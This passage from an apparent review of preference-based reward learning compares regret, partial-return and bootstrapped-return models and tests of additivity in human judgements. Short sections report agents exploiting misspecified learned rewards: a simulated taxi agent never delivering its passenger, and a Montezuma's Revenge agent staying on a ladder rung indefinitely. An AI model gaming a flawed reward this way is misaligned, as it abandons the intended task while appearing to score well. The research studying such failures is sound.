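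If nothing is left to chance, the values of the states in the middle cancel, and regret simplifies to

regret = V\*(s₀) − [partial return + V\*(s_T)]

Regret and bootstrapped return then rank clips with the same start in the same way, provided the person's estimates are right. The rankings can differ when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a level crossing gets the driver home in 5 minutes nine times out of ten and in 25 minutes otherwise, while the bypass always takes 10. The crossing is the better choice because it takes 7 minutes on average. If she takes it and has to wait for a train, her regret is 0, while the bypass would have given her a regret of 3. But her bootstrapped return is −25, which is worse than the bypass's −10. Someone comparing the two clips will therefore prefer the crossing if they judge the decision, but not if they judge the outcome.

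### The delivery study

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, first released in 2022) compared partial return and regret using people's actual choices. Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk learned to control a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each move cost one dollar on ordinary road and two on brick, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks.

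Participants then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed anyone who did badly on a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They used most of the data to fit the scale of each score and the rest to measure how well that score predicted people's answers.

| Model | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
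| Regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither model predicted them well. A model would get losses of 0.62 and 0.57 if it assigned probabilities of about 0.54 and 0.57, respectively, to every answer people chose.

A more direct test uses pairs of clips whose partial returns differed by the same amount. Among these pairs, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. They would have shown no such tendency if they had compared only partial returns.

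Knox and colleagues also learned rewards from the preferences. Both models led to near-optimal driving with large training sets, but the regret model did so more often with small ones. The comparison favoured partial return, since the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs only to help that model. Without that batch, the rewards learned with partial return produced worse driving than random moves.

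Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Suppose a driver can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that loses 10 half the time and wins a prize otherwise. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who judges by partial return and never makes mistakes ranks the win above the safe option and the safe option above the loss with either prize, so her answers don't show whether the gamble is worth taking. A person who judges by regret prefers the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it loses. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons judged by regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

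The researchers taught participants the rewards, so they could study how people turn a known reward into preferences. This leaves open whether people would judge comfort or fairness in the same way. The grid also involved no chance, so the researchers could not tell from the answers whether people cared about decisions or outcomes.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Regret, like partial return, is a sum with one number per step, so a learner that assumes partial return can fit regret-based answers perfectly, but the numbers it learns will be advantages. On the straight road, a minute of driving towards home has an advantage of 0 and a minute of driving away from it has an advantage of −2, though both take equally long. These numbers would swap if the driver's home were at the other end of the road, so the learner has learned how to reach one particular place, not what efficiency means.

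Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, asked how much mistaking optimal advantage for reward harms behaviour. It does no harm when the advantages are exact, because the best action in every state has an advantage of 0. No policy can therefore total more than 0, and only a policy that always takes a best action reaches 0.

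Learned advantages contain errors, though, which can accumulate when the agent adds the advantages up. If the learned advantages for driving round a block total +0.1 instead of something negative, an agent that maximises the sum will circle the block forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the trip, even in a task where it would do better to keep going.

Knox and colleagues tested this prediction with simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds. They compared an agent that maximised the sum of the learned numbers with one that took the action with the highest number in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the loop totals correctly predicted which did better in 73 of those. Adding clips that continue after the end of a trip, with zero reward, brought the highest number in each state closer to 0 but did not remove the errors.

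They suggest that this explains why partial return often works in practice despite describing people's judgements poorly. This is more reassuring for an engineer who wants a van to reach its destination than for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, who want the learned rewards to express what a value means.

### Separating goals from beliefs

The regret model assumes that people recognise the best action. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is less likely to hold when people have little expertise. In their delivery task, they made the best route hard to find, and regret still predicted people's answers better than partial return did.

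In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object that if people are wrong about how the world works, a learner that assumes they compare behaviour by regret will also be wrong about what they want. Suppose a woman watches two clips of a driver trying to get to her house, one in which he goes to the far end of Mill Lane and one in which he takes the main road. She prefers the first because she thinks Mill Lane comes out near her house, but it is a dead end.

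A learner that has a correct map and assumes people judge by regret must treat driving down Mill Lane as the best action. The map shows that the lane is a dead end, so driving down it makes sense only if being at the far end is rewarding in itself. The learner will therefore send drivers down the lane.

A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can explain her choice by assigning a high value V to the far end and leaving the reward at −1 per minute. It can then discard V, which reflects her false belief, and plan a route using the rewards and the correct map.

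The two can be told apart because V counts only at the end of a clip, while a reward counts wherever it occurs. If she liked the far end for its own sake, she would also like clips in which a driver visits it and comes back out. However, some pairs must contain clips that start in different places. If both clips in every pair had the same start, adding a bonus of 5 for driving to the far end and a penalty of 5 for leaving would fit the comparisons equally well, as long as V there were 5 lower.

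Marklund and Van Roy derive the bootstrapped model from two axioms about a person who cares about endless trajectories but sees only clips:

- Reward representation: some per-step reward function expresses the person's preferences between lotteries over endless trajectories.
- Alignment: the person imagines that every clip continues according to some policy and some transition probabilities, and prefers the clip whose imagined continuation makes the better lottery.

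The person can imagine a poor policy and inaccurate transitions, as long as together they imply that the starting state doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. From these axioms, Marklund and Van Roy prove that some pair of functions r and V reproduces the person's choices between clips, and that in any such pair, r expresses the person's real preferences. The person's beliefs can affect r only by adding a constant to every reward, which is harmless when trajectories never end.

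They also work out what happens when people judge by one score and the learner assumes another. The table shows whether unlimited comparisons would reliably lead to a reward that matches the person's goals.

| People judge by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
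| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption because it includes partial return as the case where V is 0 everywhere. But it doesn't help with people who judge by regret and have false beliefs.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could leave through one wall and reappear at the opposite one. The learner recovered the same reward from both, though it took about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards. The simulated people were programmed to follow the bootstrapped model, so the experiment shows that the method works if the model is right but doesn't test whether real people judge this way.

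The delivery study provides a little evidence from real people. Knox and colleagues also tried a score that adds the true V\* of the last state to the partial return, and the rewards learned with regret were at least as good as those learned with this score. But the participants had just learned the rules of the grid, so false beliefs had little chance to matter.

### Treating means as ends

If people judge by bootstrapped return and the learner assumes partial return, some of V can end up in the learned reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a small amount can be disastrous. They say that a learned reward r̂ conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and zero point,

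r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V\*

with β above 0 and at most 1. V\* is here the value function of the best policy, with rewards measured relative to that policy's long-run average.

Their example has three states, which we can picture as a taxi driver's working day. Waiting at the rank has a reward of 0. If she looks for a passenger, one gets in with probability ε each minute. Having a passenger aboard has a reward of −1 per minute, and she can deliver the passenger or keep driving around. Delivery has a reward of M, and she then returns to the rank.

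Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. She then waits 100 minutes on average for a passenger, so a full cycle takes 102 minutes and earns 99, or about 0.97 per minute, which is the best she can do. The worst she can do is keep a passenger aboard forever, which earns −1 per minute.

Now suppose that the learned reward contains just 3 per cent of the value function. Setting the value of the rank to 0, we get:

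| State | True reward | Value | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the rank | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passenger aboard | −1 | 97.06 | 1.94 |
| Passenger delivered | 100 | 99.03 | 99.97 |

Having a passenger aboard is nearly as valuable as having delivered one, because delivery is only a minute away. Under the learned reward, the full cycle earns about 1.00 per minute and driving around with the passenger earns 1.94, so an agent that maximises this reward will never let the passenger out.

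Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any positive degree of conflation if M is large enough and ε small enough. Every policy that maximises the learned average then has a true average of −1, the lowest possible. Their proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², which for 3 per cent conflation would mean a fare above 10,000, but the problem can start at much lower fares, as in the taxi example.

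A standard learner can even learn the value function V instead of the reward. Suppose each clip shows a single move, both clips in a pair start in the same state, and a chain of comparisons connects all the states. The reward in the shared state cancels, so a person who judges by bootstrapped return compares only the values of the two next states. The learner has no separate term for value, so it fits the difference in value as a difference in reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant. In the taxi example, this leads to the worst policy for any fare above about 1.01. They expect longer clips to produce a mixture of reward and value.

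Using exact advantages as rewards would avoid this problem. Driving around for another minute has an advantage of about −1.97, and delivering the passenger has an advantage of 0. The driver would therefore be penalised for failing to make progress, whereas a reward equal to V rewards her again every minute for having nearly finished.

The theorem covers only this three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect two features to be dangerous elsewhere: the agent cannot often visit high-reward states, and it can often visit some state that has high value but a reward well below average. They find both in an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward gave the agent credit for reaching the top rung, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues concede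 that real learned rewards are unlikely to be the exact mixtures of reward and value that their definition requires.

### Comparing complete trips

Much of this problem disappears if people compare complete trips. When two trips start in the same place, V\*(s₀) is the same for both, and when they end in the same place, so is V(s_T). If the environment is deterministic, only the partial returns can then differ, so all three scores give the same ranking. This holds even if the person has false beliefs about what happens after the end, because the same false estimate applies to both trips.

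Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, therefore ask for preferences between whole trajectories instead of clips. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, clips that ended in the same state also made learning faster, especially when the values were large compared with the rewards.

Comparing complete trips is a good solution for someone who studies routes from home to work, but complete trips take longer to watch. They also cannot reveal errors in the rewards for driving onto and off a bridge if those errors cancel out, whereas a clip that stops on the bridge might. Comparing complete trips also doesn't account for chance. If one driver waits for a train at the level crossing and another takes the bypass, both complete their trips, but people may still disagree about which trip was better.

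### Teaching people to judge by the model

Researchers can try to get people to judge clips the way a preference model assumes, instead of looking for a model that fits how people already judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people the calculated partial return or regret of each clip, trained them to judge by one of these scores, or changed only the wording of the question.

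Showing people the numbers brought their answers close to whichever of the two scores the researchers chose. This requires knowing the reward function in advance, so the researchers treat it as a proof of concept. Training also worked, and practitioners could use it where the reward is unknown. But when trained participants had to apply a score in a new task, their answers no longer conformed to one of the models, possibly because the work was too tiring. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only for some models in some settings.

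Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. Researchers can check this in a delivery game because they set the rewards. Fairness and comfort have no known reward to check against, and training people to add up penalties could also change what they count as fair. Their answers would then fit an additive model better, but this would not be evidence that they judged additively before the training.

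## Testing whether people's judgements of sequences add up

Four trips are enough to test whether a person's judgements add up. Suppose there are two ways to begin a drive, h₁ and h₂, which both end at a bridge, and two ways to finish it from there, k₁ and k₂. If utility is a sum, each trip is worth a number for its beginning plus a number for its ending, so

u(h₁k₁) + u(h₂k₂) = u(h₁k₂) + u(h₂k₁)

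because each side contains every beginning and every ending once. Halving both sides turns them into expected utilities. The person must therefore be indifferent between an even chance of h₁k₁ or h₂k₂ and an even chance of h₁k₂ or h₂k₁.

The additivity axiom of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh leads to the same test without mentioning rewards. The axiom allows us to swap one past for another that ends in the same state. If we replace h₁ with h₂ in the first trip of each gamble, the two gambles become

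½(h₂k₁) + ½(h₂k₂) and ½(h₂k₂) + ½(h₂k₁)

These are the same gamble, so the person must be indifferent between them. The axiom then implies that she is also indifferent between the original gambles.

The scores in the example of the driver who scrapes her neighbour's car fail this test. An even chance of "no scrape, says sorry" or "scrape, walks on" has an expected score of −1.5, while an even chance of "scrape, says sorry" or "no scrape, walks on" has an expected score of −0.5.

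### The test without gambles

Choices between gambles also depend on attitudes to risk, so the driver with a train to catch fails the test even though minutes add up when she ranks trips of known length. Experimenters can avoid this by asking for grades instead. If rewards add up and the grades follow the Bradley–Terry formula, k₁ must get the same grade against k₂ after either beginning. For the carsick driver, the lake beats the museum by 1 after the coast road and by 2 after the bypass, so the grades would be 0.73 and 0.88. If people give only yes-or-no answers, experimenters can use the proportions who choose the lake instead of grades. With 100 answers to each question, these proportions would differ by about 2.7 standard errors.

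Rankings without scores provide a weaker test. If judgements add up, the better beginning must be the same whichever ending follows, and the better ending must be the same whichever beginning came before. A reversal rules out a sum, but the absence of one proves little. The scores for scrapes and apologies, for example, contain no reversal but are not additive. With only two beginnings and two endings, a sum can reproduce any ranking that has no reversals.

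Larger designs can reveal more. Suppose a driver ranks nine trips from 1 for the worst to 9 for the best.

| | Museum | Lake | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Coast road | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Forest road | 6 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers rise along every row and down every column, so there are no reversals, but no sum can produce this ranking. She prefers the bypass and the lake to the coast road and the museum. She also prefers the coast road and the beach to the forest road and the lake. If we write each preference as an inequality between sums and add the two inequalities, the coast road and the lake cancel. The bypass and the beach must then be worth more than the forest road and the museum, but she ranks them lower.

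She violates a condition called double cancellation. Designs with more beginnings and endings need longer cancellation conditions, because a ranking can satisfy all the short ones and still be inconsistent over a longer chain. All of these conditions follow one rule. If we redistribute the endings in any list of trips among the beginnings, the new trips cannot all be better than the ones they replace. Abel and colleagues use linear programming to look for rewards that fit a set of comparisons, and the same method can check all of these conditions at once.

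### Remembered pain

Psychologists have mainly used other designs to study how people judge sequences, many of them involving pain. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), participants held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed to 15 °C. Most felt less pain during the extra 30 seconds, but the water still hurt. When they later chose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one.

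If the reward at each moment were minus the pain felt, the longer trial would have the lower total, because it adds more pain to the same first minute. Most participants were evidently not adding up pain, but this doesn't rule out every sum of per-step rewards. A modeller could give the longer trial the higher total by assigning a large enough positive reward to the warming of the water.

In *Patients' Memories of Painful Medical Treatments*, Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in hospital patients. They had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, and judge the total pain afterwards. The procedures lasted from a few minutes to more than an hour, but the patients did not remember the long ones as especially bad. Their judgements correlated with the worst pain and the pain in the last three minutes.

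In *Memories of Colonoscopy* (2003), Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman tested the effect of the ending in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place briefly at the end, which was uncomfortable but less painful. These patients rated the whole experience as less unpleasant (4.4 compared with 4.9 on a ten-point scale) and were somewhat more likely to return for another examination.

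Psychologists summarise such findings as the peak-end rule, which says that people judge an episode by the average of its worst moment and its last, and as duration neglect, which means that its length hardly matters. The peak-end rule is not a sum, but the beginnings-and-endings test can miss this if the worst moment always falls in the beginning. The rule then gives half the beginning's peak plus half the ending's last moment, which is a sum of two parts. The experimenter therefore needs painful spikes in both halves. In this example, each trip lasts four minutes, with pain rated from 0 to 10.

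| Beginning, ending | Pain by minute | Peak-end average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Calm, spike | 5, 5, 9, 4 | 6.5 | 23 |
| Spike, calm | 9, 5, 5, 4 | 6.5 | 23 |
| Spike, spike | 9, 5, 9, 4 | 6.5 | 27 |

Someone who adds up pain is indifferent between one certain spike and an even chance of none or two, because the average total is 23 either way. But someone who follows the peak-end rule prefers the gamble, because a second spike doesn't raise the peak-end score. The gamble's average score is 5.5, compared with 6.5 for the certain spike.

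Later findings are more consistent about duration than about endings. *All's Well That Ends (and Peaks) Well?* (Alaybek and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results and found that the peak-end average correlated at about 0.58 with people's overall evaluations. The plain average of all moments predicted the evaluations about as well, and duration had almost no effect. In *Questioning the End Effect* (2016), Tully and Meyvis found in several experiments no general tendency to give endings extra weight. *Combining Experiences Over Time* reports experiments that varied both the duration of pain and the pattern of its intensity, and found that the trend in the later part of the experience also mattered.

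If people average over all moments, they are not adding them up, but averages and totals can rank episodes differently only when the episodes differ in length. Much of this evidence therefore counts against additivity across episodes of different lengths, and less of it against additivity among episodes of the same length.

### Plans and imagined lives

Memory plays a smaller role when people choose between plans. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes* (1993), George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people about restaurant dinners. Most respondents preferred a French dinner to a Greek one, and 80 per cent of those who did wanted it in one month rather than two. But when the plan included both dinners, a month apart, 57 per cent of the same group wanted the Greek dinner first.

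An undiscounted sum is the same in either order. A sum whose rewards depend on the date could reproduce both majorities, but only if postponing a dinner by a month mattered more for the Greek dinner than for the French one. That seems unlikely, since people liked the French dinner better. Loewenstein and Prelec conclude that people who see several events as a sequence want it to improve.

Another of their examples comes close to the ranking test. People chose which weekend to have a French dinner, and would otherwise eat at home. A large majority chose to wait rather than have it on the first weekend. When a lobster dinner was already fixed for the last weekend, that majority disappeared, presumably because waiting would bring the two dinners close together. If a plan's value were the sum of its rewards, the lobster dinner would add the same amount to both plans and could not affect which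 is better, even if rewards depended on the date.

A sum of per-step rewards might still fit people's judgements if the state recorded how long someone had been waiting and when she last ate out. Looking forward to a dinner is pleasant, and two treats in quick succession may each give less pleasure. Adding these details is the same fix as splitting Mill Lane according to whom the driver has promised a lift, and it requires the modeller to guess what people are responding to.

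In *End Effects of Rated Life Quality*, Diener, Wirtz and Oishi (2001) asked people to rate the lives of fictional characters. Adding five pleasant but less happy years to a very happy life lowered its rating, and doubling a life's length made little difference. The descriptions were on the page, so faulty memory can't be the only cause of duration neglect. However, people may have been rating a life's average quality rather than its total.

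### Is a remembered judgement a considered one?

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin defend adding up moments as a standard for evaluating experiences, while accepting that people's memories don't follow it. They imagine an impartial observer who compares episodes by how much pleasure or pain each moment contains. The observer's comparisons should meet these conditions:

- Adding a period with neither pleasure nor pain changes nothing.
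- More pleasure at some moment never makes the episode worse.
- Replacing part of an episode with a better part makes the whole better.

They prove that the observer must then rank episodes by a sum over time. The observer adds up a function of the momentary ratings, not the ratings themselves, because a pain rated 8 need not be exactly twice as bad as a pain rated 4.

Additivity depends mainly on the condition about replacing parts. This condition is plausible because Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin require the score for each moment to include the effects of everything that came before. If a large lunch spoils someone's dinner, the dinner gets a lower score, and if pain eases, the relief raises the score for that moment. By this standard, if the last 30 seconds of the longer cold-water trial are unpleasant on balance, that trial is worse than the shorter one, and the people who chose to repeat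 it made a mistake.

This is a good argument about felt pleasure and pain, but it does not extend easily to other values. Fairness in dividing the school run, for example, is not a feeling that occurs each morning, so there may be no momentary scores to add up. Velleman would also reject the condition about replacing parts, because he thinks later events can change what earlier ones contributed to a life.

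The momentary ratings are also open to question, because asking patients to rate their pain every minute may change the pain. Read and Loewenstein (1999) describe experiments in which people put their fingers in ice-cold water. Those who attended to the sensation typically judged it less unpleasant than those who tried to distract themselves.

Doctors face this problem in practice if prolonging a procedure can make a patient remember it as less painful. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less*, argues that the experiments create no serious ethical dilemma for them, though the results may have surprising implications for ordinary assumptions about pain. The colonoscopy trial gives another reason to care about memory, because a patient who remembers less pain may return for an examination that protects her health. That benefit comes after the episode, so a sum over a longer period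 could include it.

How people are asked to judge an experience affects how much its duration counts. Ariely and Loewenstein (2000), in *When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?*, argue that people who rate an unpleasant experience on a scale may take the question to be about its intensity, or compare the experience with others of its kind. A two-hour flight and a ten-hour flight could both get a 6, each judged by the standards for flights of that length. People attended more to duration when they answered in ways that reduced these influences. This is a reason for Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues to prefer direct comparisons to rating each trajectory separately, which they suggest as an alternative.

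An experimenter who wants considered judgements could show people a map of both trips with the length and quality of every segment. People then wouldn't have to remember the trips, but seeing a list of numbers might prompt them to add the numbers up. To guard against this, the experimenter could describe the trips in several ways and check whether the answers stay the same.

### Reward models with memory

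Machine-learning researchers usually test the assumption indirectly, by fitting one model in which the reward depends only on the current state and action and another in which it can depend on earlier steps, then comparing the results.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, score a clip by a weighted sum:

score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_H r_H

Each reward r depends on everything up to that step, while each weight w depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average of the rewards. This lets the model emphasise a few important moments, as the peak-end rule does. If all the weights are equal and the rewards don't depend on earlier steps, the model ranks clips of equal length as the usual model does.

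*PrefMMT* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) processes states and actions separately before combining them, and adds up the resulting history-dependent rewards. Both groups also tested a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of the past from step to step. They trained simulated robots on the learned rewards. The table shows average scores for AntMaze, where a legged robot navigates a maze, and average success rates for Meta-World, where a robot arm opens drawers and presses buttons.

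| Reward model | AntMaze, Kim and colleagues | AntMaze, Zhao and colleagues | Meta-World, Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present state and action only | 20.16 | 17.30 | 63.29 |
| LSTM | 24.29 | 9.42 | 62.44 |
| Preference Transformer | 49.35 | 41.08 | 62.34 |
| PrefMMT | not tested | 56.42 | 73.11 |

Memory alone does not explain these differences. The LSTM could also use the past, but it did little better than the model without memory in one AntMaze comparison and worse in the other. On Meta-World, only PrefMMT beat the model without memory, and it lost that advantage when Zhao and colleagues removed either of its two main parts, even though both reduced versions could still use the past.

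The scores also measure how well robots perform a task, not how well a model predicts people's judgements. Kim and colleagues found that their model also did well when a program produced the labels by adding up per-step rewards, so history could not have influenced the labels. They suggest that the model uses the past to produce rewards that are easier for a robot to learn from. A better-performing robot is therefore weak evidence that people's judgements depend on history.

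Preference Transformer also reports evidence from people. The program's labels often disagreed with the researchers' own, partly because a human notices which way the robot is heading. This could mean that judgements depend on the past, but it would also fit Knox and colleagues' finding that people consider where a clip leaves the agent. A clearer case is a one-legged robot that learned to do a double backflip with Preference Transformer but not with the model without memory, because the reward has to reflect how many rotations the robot has completed.

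Zhao and colleagues directly tested predictions of human answers on 50 new pairs of trajectories. They tested only the four tasks where another model had produced better robot performance than PrefMMT, and compared PrefMMT with that model. PrefMMT's predictions correlated more closely with the human answers on all four tasks. However, only one task, closing a window, compared PrefMMT with the model without memory, so the test offers little evidence about additivity.

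### What a sum of remembered rewards can prove

All three models with memory in the table still add up or average their step scores, but they let a step's reward depend on more than the present state and action. Once rewards may depend on the whole past, adding them up no longer restricts how a model can score a whole sequence. If such a model predicts people better, the recorded state lacks something that matters to them, but this doesn't show how they combine the parts of a trip.

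*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) uses multiple instance learning, which means learning about the items in a bag when only the bag as a whole has a label. Here the bag is a trajectory, and its label is the total reward. One of the paper's LSTMs reads the entire trajectory and predicts this total from its final internal state, rather than by adding up per-step rewards. Anyone who needs per-step rewards can take the differences between its successive predictions.

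In one of Early and colleagues' five tasks, an agent gets nothing from a treasure zone unless it has collected a key, and the recorded state contains only the agent's position. The mean squared error for the total reward was 7.76 for a model without memory, 0.36 for the LSTM that predicts the total directly, and 0.39 for the best of the LSTMs that add up predicted step rewards. The direct model was much worse at recovering the rewards of individual steps. Early and colleagues suggest that this is because its estimates of them are never checked during training.

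The researchers generated these labels with formulas they had designed to depend on the past, so the experiments show that the models can detect such dependence when it exists. The researchers left tests with human labels to future work. Elahi and colleagues' method also avoids per-step sums, and they too tested it only in simulation.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Research on animals has compared these two kinds of reward by how well they predict new behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an animal switches between hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The reward in a mode can depend on only the animal's current location or also on its earlier ones.

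The researchers used recordings of ten thirsty mice that moved freely for seven hours in a labyrinth with 127 locations. A port at the end of one path gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers divided the recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, fitted the models to 80 per cent of them and used the fitted models to predict the rest. Models whose rewards depended on two successive locations predicted better than models whose rewards depended on one, and including three or four locations improved the predictions further.

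In the mode that Ke and colleagues call exploring, a mouse already at the port had an estimated reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, on a scale from 0 to 1. A mouse arriving from elsewhere had an estimated reward of 0.7 for reaching the port. They note that this makes sense because a mouse that has just drunk must wait for more water. But the previous location may then only indicate whether the port is ready. A model whose state included the port's timer might predict the mice's behaviour just as well without making the reward depend on history.

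Their other dataset contained 159 trajectories of mice in an empty arena, recorded as sequences of behaviours such as sniffing and grooming. Here the history-dependent rewards predicted new trajectories less well. Ke and colleagues attribute this to having merged repeated behaviours into single steps, which made the time between steps vary widely. They also conclude that these mice's behaviour did not depend on longer history. But if merging the steps obscured the effects of history, the comparison cannot rule them out.

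### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test on people would combine the crossed design with prediction of new answers. Suppose the experimenter chooses three beginnings and three endings that meet at a bridge. All nine trips should have the same number of steps, so that disagreements about duration don't determine the result. The beginnings must also end in the same model state, so if the state includes the time of day, they must all reach the bridge at the same time.

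The experimenter should then withhold whole trips, not just random pairs. Under a sum, the scores of five suitable trips determine the other four. For example, with h₁k₁ as a reference,

u(h₂k₂) = u(h₂k₁) + u(h₁k₂) − u(h₁k₁)

If the experimenter withholds only random pairs, a flexible model may still learn a separate score for every trip from the remaining pairs. Withholding every pair that includes h₂k₂ means the model has to predict how a familiar beginning and a familiar ending combine.

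Some questions should appear twice to show how consistent people are, because a model's errors can't be judged without knowing this. Suppose people give the same answer both times in 80 per cent of cases. If they answer independently each time, and give their favoured answer with the same probability on every question, that probability is about 0.89. No model could then predict more than 89 per cent of single answers correctly, so 87 per cent would be a good result for an additive model. The repeated questions should be far apart, because people who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are.

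The experimenter should also run both models on artificial answers generated from a known sum, with the same amount of noise as people's answers. If the history-dependent model does better there too, its success on people's answers may have nothing to do with history.

If people's judgements don't add up, a second round can test an explanation. Suppose the coast road changes how much better the lake is than the museum, and carsickness seems to be the reason. The experimenter could repeat the test with two new beginnings that both leave the driver carsick, and again with two that both leave her well. If the judgements add up within both pairs, recording carsickness in the state is enough for these trips. If they don't, something else about the past still matters, or people combine the parts in some way other than adding.

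## Weighing several values and estimating the weights from behaviour

A driver who cares about several values has to combine each route's scores on those values before she can choose. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that she multiplies the score for each value by a non-negative weight and adds up the results. If they are right, an observer who knows the scores can estimate her weights from the routes she takes.

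### Two routes and two weights

The driver with weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability chooses between a short route through the congested city centre and a slightly slower highway that uses much less fuel.

| Route | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | 2 × (−1.8) − 2.0 = −5.6 |
| Highway | −2.1 | −1.2 | 2 × (−2.1) − 1.2 = −5.4 |

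The highway has the higher weighted score, although the city route is more efficient and efficiency has the larger weight. (The paper's wording swaps the two routes here, but its numbers are clear.) The city route is ahead by 0.3 on efficiency and behind by 0.8 on sustainability, so it would score higher only if efficiency had more than about 2.7 times the weight of sustainability. If the driver makes no mistakes, a trip on the highway shows only that her ratio of efficiency weight to sustainability weight is at most about 2.7.

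The weights also depend on the units, so saying that efficiency matters twice as much to the driver as sustainability means nothing unless the modeller states them. Suppose one point of efficiency stands for ten minutes and one point of sustainability for a litre of fuel. The city route then takes 18 minutes and 2.0 litres, and the highway 21 minutes and 1.2 litres. If the modeller measures efficiency in minutes but keeps the weights at 2 and 1, the sums become −38 and −43.2, and the city route scores higher. To describe the same driver, the modeller has to lower the efficiency weight to 0.2.

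In either set of units, she will spend up to five extra minutes to save a litre. The highway saves 0.8 litres, which is worth four minutes to her, and takes only three minutes longer.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues divide each cost in Shanghai by the highest total for any path, which makes the units depend on the map. If the highest totals are 60 minutes and 6 litres, this driver's weights, scaled to add up to 1, are 0.67 for efficiency and 0.33 for sustainability. In a more congested town where the highest totals are 120 minutes and 6 litres, they are 0.8 and 0.2, so she would seem to care more about efficiency there even though she still trades five minutes for a litre. Comparing two drivers on the same map avoids this problem.

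Linear weights imply that the exchange rate stays the same, however long the trip is and however much fuel the driver has already used. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) mentions resources traded on an open market as a case where this holds. Fuel has a market price, and so does the time of a driver who works by the hour. Fairness and care for others have no market price, so a constant exchange rate is a much stronger assumption for them.

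### One reward for each step

With linear weights, it makes no difference whether we add up the steps first or the values first. Suppose the highway route consists of two segments:

| Segment | Efficiency | Sustainability | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −1.0 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Second | −1.1 | −0.7 | −2.9 |
| Total | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

In general, for two values,

w₁ Σ R₁(s, a) + w₂ Σ R₂(s, a) = Σ [w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a)]

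The expression in square brackets is a single per-step reward that represents the agent, so we can use ordinary planning methods to find the agent's best route and ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to search for the weights.

Most other ways of combining values lack this property. Suppose a driver judges a trip by whichever value it serves worst, and takes two steps that score (1, 0) and (0, 1). The totals are (1, 1), so the trip scores 1, but each step scored separately gets 0, and the sum is 0. Her best next step also depends on her past, because after (1, 0) she needs (0, 1), and vice versa. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) notes that under non-linear rules in general, the combined returns are no longer additive, so the best policy can depend on history.

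### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

If a driver takes the city route on Monday and the highway on Tuesday, both choices can be optimal under the same weights only if those weights score the two routes equally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced a method that can fit such behaviour because it gives every route some probability.

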